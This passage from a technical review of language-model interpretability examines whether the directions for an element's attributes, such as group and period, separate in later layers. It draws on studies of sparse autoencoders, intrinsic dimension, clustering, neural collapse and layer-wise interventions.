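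The opposite error, merging, can distort the measured angles between attributes. Suppose a model represents "metal" with the direction **w₁** and whatever is specific to magnesium with **w₂**, which is orthogonal to **w₁** and equally long. Magnesium's hidden state is then **w₁** + **w₂**. A dictionary containing **w₁** and **w₂** needs two active latents to reconstruct this state. Replacing **w₂** with **w₁** + **w₂** in the dictionary reduces that to one and halves the penalty. The "metal" latent then does not activate for magnesium, and the cosine between the dictionary's two directions is 0.71, although the model's directions are orthogonal.

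This effect, called absorption, occurs in real models. In Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words beginning with S failed to activate on "short" because a latent for that word activated instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that dictionaries with too few active latents mix correlated features, and concluded that most commonly used dictionaries have this problem. The features of elements in the periodic table are correlated.

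Larger dictionaries do not necessarily help. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that, for one layer of Gemma 2-2B, latents from wider dictionaries responded less reliably to texts similar to those that had activated them. Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe a test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, where two common kinds of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions.

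The latents a dictionary learns also depend on the random starting point of training, to a degree that varies between layers and models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of latents that reappeared in a dictionary trained from another starting point ranged from about 6% to about 70%. Shi and colleagues report that unstable latents tend to lie in subspaces that do reappear, so the information may be stable even when its division into latents isn't. If so, comparing attributes across layers would be safer with subspaces than with single latents.

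### From all features to magnesium's attributes

Even a perfect count of features would leave the hypothesis largely untested, because how crowded a layer is does not determine the angle between two particular attributes. The number of features could halve between two layers because unrelated features disappeared, while the angle between magnesium's group and period stayed the same or even shrank.

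A more relevant study would follow only the latents that respond to an element's attributes. The necessary dictionaries exist for Llama-3.1-8B, one of Lei and Cooper's models. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes Llama Scope, a collection that covers the model's layers. Researchers could look for latents that track group or period across many elements, compare the subspaces these latents span at each layer, and test them for causal separation. They would first have to check that such latents exist, since a dictionary may instead have separate latents for individual elements, such as magnesium and calcium.

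## The geometry of whole layers

Some researchers use probes and dictionaries to examine a layer one direction at a time. Others run many prompts through a model, treat the hidden states at one layer as a cloud of points, and measure the cloud's shape. Comparing these shapes across layers shows where the representation changes most.

The angle between two attributes does affect the shape. Suppose two elements differ by Δ₁ in one attribute and by Δ₂ in another, and the attribute directions are **a₁** and **a₂**. If nothing else differs, the squared distance between their hidden states is

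Δ₁²|**a₁**|² + Δ₂²|**a₂**|² + 2Δ₁Δ₂(**a₁** · **a₂**)

Angular separation would shrink the last term to zero, but the distance also changes if one attribute fades or if later layers add unrelated differences. Whole-layer studies are therefore better for finding where a change happens than for determining what changed.

### How many dimensions the cloud has

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud is the number of coordinates needed to move around within it. Researchers estimate it from distances between neighbours. On a line, the radius around a point must double to take in twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it grows only by a factor of √2, and in d dimensions by 2 to the power 1/d. This gives a rough estimate:

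d ≈ ln 2 / ln(distance to neighbour number 2k / distance to neighbour number k)

A ratio of 1.07 corresponds to about ten dimensions. The elements on Lei and Cooper's spiral would have an intrinsic dimension of 1 because they lie along a curve, even though it takes three coordinates to describe the spiral.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that the intrinsic dimension rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls. The peak was much lower for random text and absent in untrained models, so the peak comes from what the model has learned. According to a summary in *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), the five models studied had hidden states of about 4,000 numbers, but their intrinsic dimension was only on the order of ten. Better models had a higher peak and reached it earlier. Around the peak, syntax and meaning became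 easier to probe, while surface features of the text became harder to recover.

The peak also seems to divide the network into two parts. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), layers before the peak were not similar to layers after it. A layer's dimension also correlated at 0.85 with how well it predicted brain activity in people processing language.

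The peak does not appear in every setting. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, recorded hidden states while Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and found that the intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers. They also gave the model word sequences that follow the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The hidden states for the two vocabularies were most alike in the middle layers, where the identity of the words was harder to recover. These results support the earlier finding that surface features give way to something more abstract in the middle layers, but not the finding that intrinsic dimension peaks there.

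Even a reliable peak would reveal little about angular separation. Two attributes whose directions meet at 53° span a plane, and so do two attributes at a right angle, so the intrinsic dimension is 2 in both cases. The effective dimension D, calculated from the variances along the principal components, does respond to the angle. For two uncorrelated attributes of equal variance whose directions have a cosine of c,

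D = 2 / (1 + c²)

so D would rise from 1.47 to 2 as the cosine fell from 0.6 to 0. Selection would push D the other way, because fading attributes leave less variance in their directions. A falling dimension near the output would therefore fit selection better, although a cloud of hidden states from varied text contains far more than two attributes.

### From clusters by subject to clusters by answer

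In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) followed a question's subject, such as chemistry, and its correct answer (A, B, C or D) through the layers. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They studied models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and took all measurements at the last token of the prompt.

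To find clusters, they estimated the density of hidden states around each point and looked for peaks, where the density is higher than in the surrounding area. They merged two peaks if the dip between them was so shallow that it could be due to chance. They then compared the clusters with the subjects and the answers, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The ARI is based on whether two groupings agree, for each pair of prompts, on whether the pair belongs together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

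When each prompt began with five worked examples, the clusters in early layers matched the subjects closely. The ARI reached 0.82 in Llama 3 8B, 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral 7B. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, more than 80% of the prompts came from a single subject. Without examples, the ARI stayed below 0.27.

The examples in the prompts may have produced some of this clustering. MMLU supplies only five examples per subject, and prompts usually use the ones that match the question's subject. If these prompts did so, all prompts on one subject shared most of their text. This overlap in text would not easily explain why related subjects, such as statistics and computer science, formed neighbouring clusters.

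Halfway through Llama 3 8B, the number of clusters fell within a few layers from between 60 and 70 to between 10 and 20 when the prompt included worked examples. The intrinsic dimension peaked at around layer 16 of 32 and dropped sharply over the next three layers.

Clusters by answer appeared in the second half of the layers, but not in every model. After fine-tuning on MMLU questions, the ARI between clusters and answers rose to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B and 0.45 in Llama 3 70B. With worked examples instead of fine-tuning, it stayed below 0.05 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, although these models answered about as accurately as their fine-tuned versions. Only the 70B models formed answer clusters without fine-tuning. In Llama 3 70B, five large clusters held about 80% of the prompts between layers 40 and 77, and in each of four of them, more than 90% of the prompts had the same answer.

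The smaller models show that a model can choose the right answer without forming a cluster for each possible answer. The hidden state only has to lie on the correct side of a boundary, however close to it.

Where answer clusters form, they are evidence of class separation. The change from subject to answer also looks like selection, but clusters show only the largest differences between hidden states. If the average states for two subjects lie one unit apart and those for two answers lie ten units apart, the states will cluster by answer, but a linear probe may still recover the subject perfectly. The study also did not measure the angle between the directions for subject and answer, so it cannot show the two attributes moving apart. Subject and answer are also not related in the way that group and period are, since a chemistry question is about as likely as a history question to have the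 answer A.

### Why classes do not collapse completely

In networks trained to classify, class separation can go much further. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes the end state, called neural collapse, by four properties of the last layer:

- All hidden states of a class shrink to the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
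- The classifier's weight vector for each class points towards that class's average.
- The network in effect chooses the class with the nearest average.

For C classes, the cosine between any two averages is then −1/(C − 1). With four answer letters, it would be −1/3, and the averages would be the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that almost all of the reduction in spread within classes took place in the shallower layers, while the angles between class averages kept growing up to the final layer. These angles are between values of one attribute, such as group 1 and group 2, whereas the angular separation in this hypothesis is between the directions of different attributes, such as group and period.

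Language models stay far from complete collapse. Complete collapse would also complete selection, because all prompts with the answer "2" would end in the same hidden state and no probe could distinguish a question about magnesium from one about calcium. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) divides the variance of hidden states in 14 models into differences between contexts of the same token, between tokens in the same category, and between categories. In all but one model, context accounted for 79–91% of the variance and token identity for only 4–13%.

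This makes sense for text, because neural collapse requires consistent labels and balanced classes, while the same context can continue in several ways and some tokens are far more common than others. Equal angles between the averages of all C classes also require at least C − 1 dimensions, so a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens could not have them in 8,192 dimensions. The large variance within each class leaves room for attributes that the prompt does not ask for, which fits the incomplete selection that Lei and Cooper found.

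### A late switch from context to prediction

The measurements described so far are correlational. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, combined geometry with interventions in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One of their tasks was calendar arithmetic, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". They changed hidden states in two ways at every layer:

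- *Changing the input.* They added the difference between the average states for "February" and "January" to the state at "January". If this works, the model should move from "May" towards "June".
- *Changing the output.* They grouped the prompts by the model's answer and calculated the average last-token state for each group. They then added the difference between the averages for "June" and "May" to the last token's state.

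The effect is the change in the score of the new answer minus the change in the score of the old one. Changing the input had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the output did in the last third. The results were similar for days of the week and hours on a clock, and the estimated point where the larger effect switched from input to output differed between tasks by at most 2.5% of the model's depth.

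The switch fits Agarwal's experiment with capitals, where late changes at the entity's own token also had little effect. It shows when the answer forms at the last token, but not how the model arranges the attributes of a month or an element.

The geometry changed more gradually. Haim and McNamee compared hidden states for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. In the late layers, the angle between the states of two different tokens increasingly reflected how different the model's next-word predictions were. To test whether the angle matters, they changed either the direction or the length of a state and kept the other fixed. Changing the direction of the last token's state in the late layers changed the answer, while changing the length had almost no effect anywhere.

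Part of this result follows from the architecture. These models rescale the last hidden state to a standard length before the unembedding, so its direction must encode the prediction. The angles here are between whole hidden states, such as one that predicts "May" and another that predicts "June". These angles can grow even if the directions of two attributes do not change.

### Subspaces that persist across layers

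A layer's hidden states usually vary mostly within a subspace, and principal angles measure how much two such subspaces overlap. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions orthogonal to that first pair, and so on. The subspaces are identical if all the angles are 0° and orthogonal if all are 90°.

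In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this measure on Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in Lei and Cooper's study. The model named everyday objects from their descriptions, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite", and was right 88% of the time when given 24 worked examples. For each layer, they took the principal components that cover 95% of the variance. They then averaged the squared cosines of the principal angles between layers.

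The subspaces changed quickly from layer to layer until about layer 36 to 40 of 80. From there to the late layers, the subspaces of different layers overlapped strongly. Xu and colleagues removed, isolated and transplanted the part of the hidden state that lies in a subspace shared by these layers, and concluded that the model's predictions depend on that part.

Two attributes could move apart inside a subspace that stays the same, so this need not contradict a reorganisation near the output. Xu and colleagues found that the arrangement of the objects within the shared subspace was also nearly identical from middle to late layers, but they found this subspace by fitting a separate linear map to each layer to make the layers agree. Such a map can hide a change in the angle between two attributes, much as Lei and Cooper's maps could turn one attribute's hidden states into another's.

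*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) gives the hypothesis somewhat more support. It reports that higher layers represent the context of a task more regularly, in a way that generalises better from one condition to another, and that this tends to strengthen with model size. In the periodic table, a comparable pattern would be that the step from group 1 to group 2 points in the same direction in every period. That would make the group easier to change on its own, but it would not guarantee that the directions of group and period are orthogonal, because a regular grid can be slanted.

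### Maps that fade and layers that suit other tasks

Singh and Chopra compared hidden states with people's judgements using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether two sets of distances match. The match peaked at a different depth for each domain, first for taste, then for pitch, colour and emotion, and mostly faded in later layers. The colours formed a circle at their peak in the early-middle layers, and the pitches formed an arc.

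Their prompts gave each colour as a code, such as #9B081A, and asked for a description. Near the output, the hidden state has to make the first word of that description likely, so the hidden states for two similar reds may diverge if the model begins their descriptions differently. This would be the same kind of shift towards the next token that Lei and Cooper observed with question prompts.

The emotion comparison comes closest to testing several attributes together, because it used people's ratings of how pleasant, intense and controlling each emotion is. The match with these ratings stayed fairly stable into the late layers. If the directions for pleasantness and intensity had moved much closer together or further apart, the distances between emotions should have changed too. The match is too approximate to rule out a smaller change.

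Middle layers are also often more useful than final ones for tasks other than predicting the next word. Skean and colleagues compared layers across many models and tasks and found that intermediate layers consistently did better than final ones, as summarised in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025). The advantage was clearest in models that predict the next token. This is what we would expect if later layers select the next word, since a state specialised for one word carries less information that other tasks can use.

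Which layers are most useful depends on the task. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B short texts such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to recognise 20 features of objects, such as whether they are edible. Accuracy was highest in layers 2 to 7 of 28, then fell, and rose again briefly at the end. Relations between two objects, such as a church and an organ, were clearest in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between four objects were clearest in layers 10 to 15.

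Bogdan then added about 100 words of filler and tested the classifiers at the last word. They still performed well above chance on the objects at the start of the text, and now worked best in deeper layers. A late hidden state can therefore retain information that has little to do with the next word.

Experiments that delete layers offer a different view of the same decline. Kowshik and Loftus describe a study by Vedang Lad and colleagues, who removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in five models. The models coped well with changes to the middle layers but not to the first or last ones. Lad and colleagues call the final stage "residual sharpening", in which the model suppresses irrelevant features and adjusts its confidence. Suppressing features in this way selects among them and does not require the angles between the remaining ones to grow.

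### When superposition makes layers look different

Several of these studies rely on similarity measures, which superposition can distort. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analysed RSA, linear regression and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether inputs that are similar in one representation are also similar in another. They considered two networks that store exactly the same n features in m dimensions, but along independently chosen random directions. The expected RSA or CKA score is then about

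m / (m + n)

With 8,192 dimensions and 100,000 features, the measured similarity would be only 0.08, although both networks contain the same information. Two networks that share only some of their features can even score higher than two with identical features, if the identical pair has fewer dimensions to represent them. When Liu and colleagues first used sparse autoencoders to recover the features, they regained most of the lost similarity. In pretrained vision models, similarity was also mostly higher when they calculated it from the autoencoder's features.

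Each layer adds to the state it receives, so the directions in neighbouring layers of one model are not independent. The distortion should therefore be smaller than the formula suggests, but it could grow over many layers as the directions change. Low similarity between early and late layers may then mean only that the model stores the same features along different directions. High similarity is more reliable evidence, so this problem casts less doubt on Xu and colleagues' finding that middle and late layers share a subspace than on the sharp break before those layers.

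### Gradual or abrupt

The studies place the main change at different depths, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Models | What changes | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doimo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Intrinsic dimension and number of clusters fall | about 0.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Main subspace becomes stable | 0.45–0.50 |
| Haim and McNamee | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Changing the last token becomes more effective than changing the input | about 0.67 |

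According to *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024), every layer reduces the prediction error by about the same factor. If 80 layers reduced an error from 100 to 1, each would cut it by about 5.6%. The error would be 10 after layer 40, so the first half would remove 90 points and the second half only 9. This progress would look even on a logarithmic scale and heavily front-loaded on a linear one, so whether the change looks gradual depends on the scale.

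A model's prediction can improve steadily from layer to layer even if the way the model stores it changes abruptly. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used principal angles to compare the directions that the lenses of neighbouring layers correct most. The similarity between neighbouring layers' directions rose over the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%.

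In the middle phase, the lens came to rank the model's final choice first in about 56% of cases, while the logit lens did so in only 3–10%. In the last phase, the logit lens reached 30–50%, and the layers' additions became up to ten times larger. The model's choice of token was thus largely determined before the layers moved that information into the directions that the unembedding reads. Lombardo and colleagues describe the early candidates as being "in superposition", but the gap between the lenses shows only that the information lies along directions other than those of the unembedding. Their method also looks for one boundary in each half of the network, so it would find three phases even in a smooth curve.

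Model family, size and training all affect the pattern. The transition at the peak in dimension was more gradual in Pythia models than in others, and Llama 2 7B had no such peak. Doimo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly changed the second half of the network. Bogdan found two peaks for relations between objects in Llama 3.3 70B, at layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33 of 80, whereas the small model had one.

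Model size also complicates comparisons by relative depth. In Lombardo and colleagues' models, the middle phase grew with the number of layers, while the last phase stayed nearly the same length. If the last phase were six layers long, it would begin at 0.75 of the depth in a 24-layer model but at 0.93 in an 80-layer one. In all of Lei and Cooper's models, the gap between requested and unrequested attributes began to grow at about 0.6 of the depth, which is around layer 48 in the largest. Selection would then start well before the model converts its answer into the form the unembedding uses.
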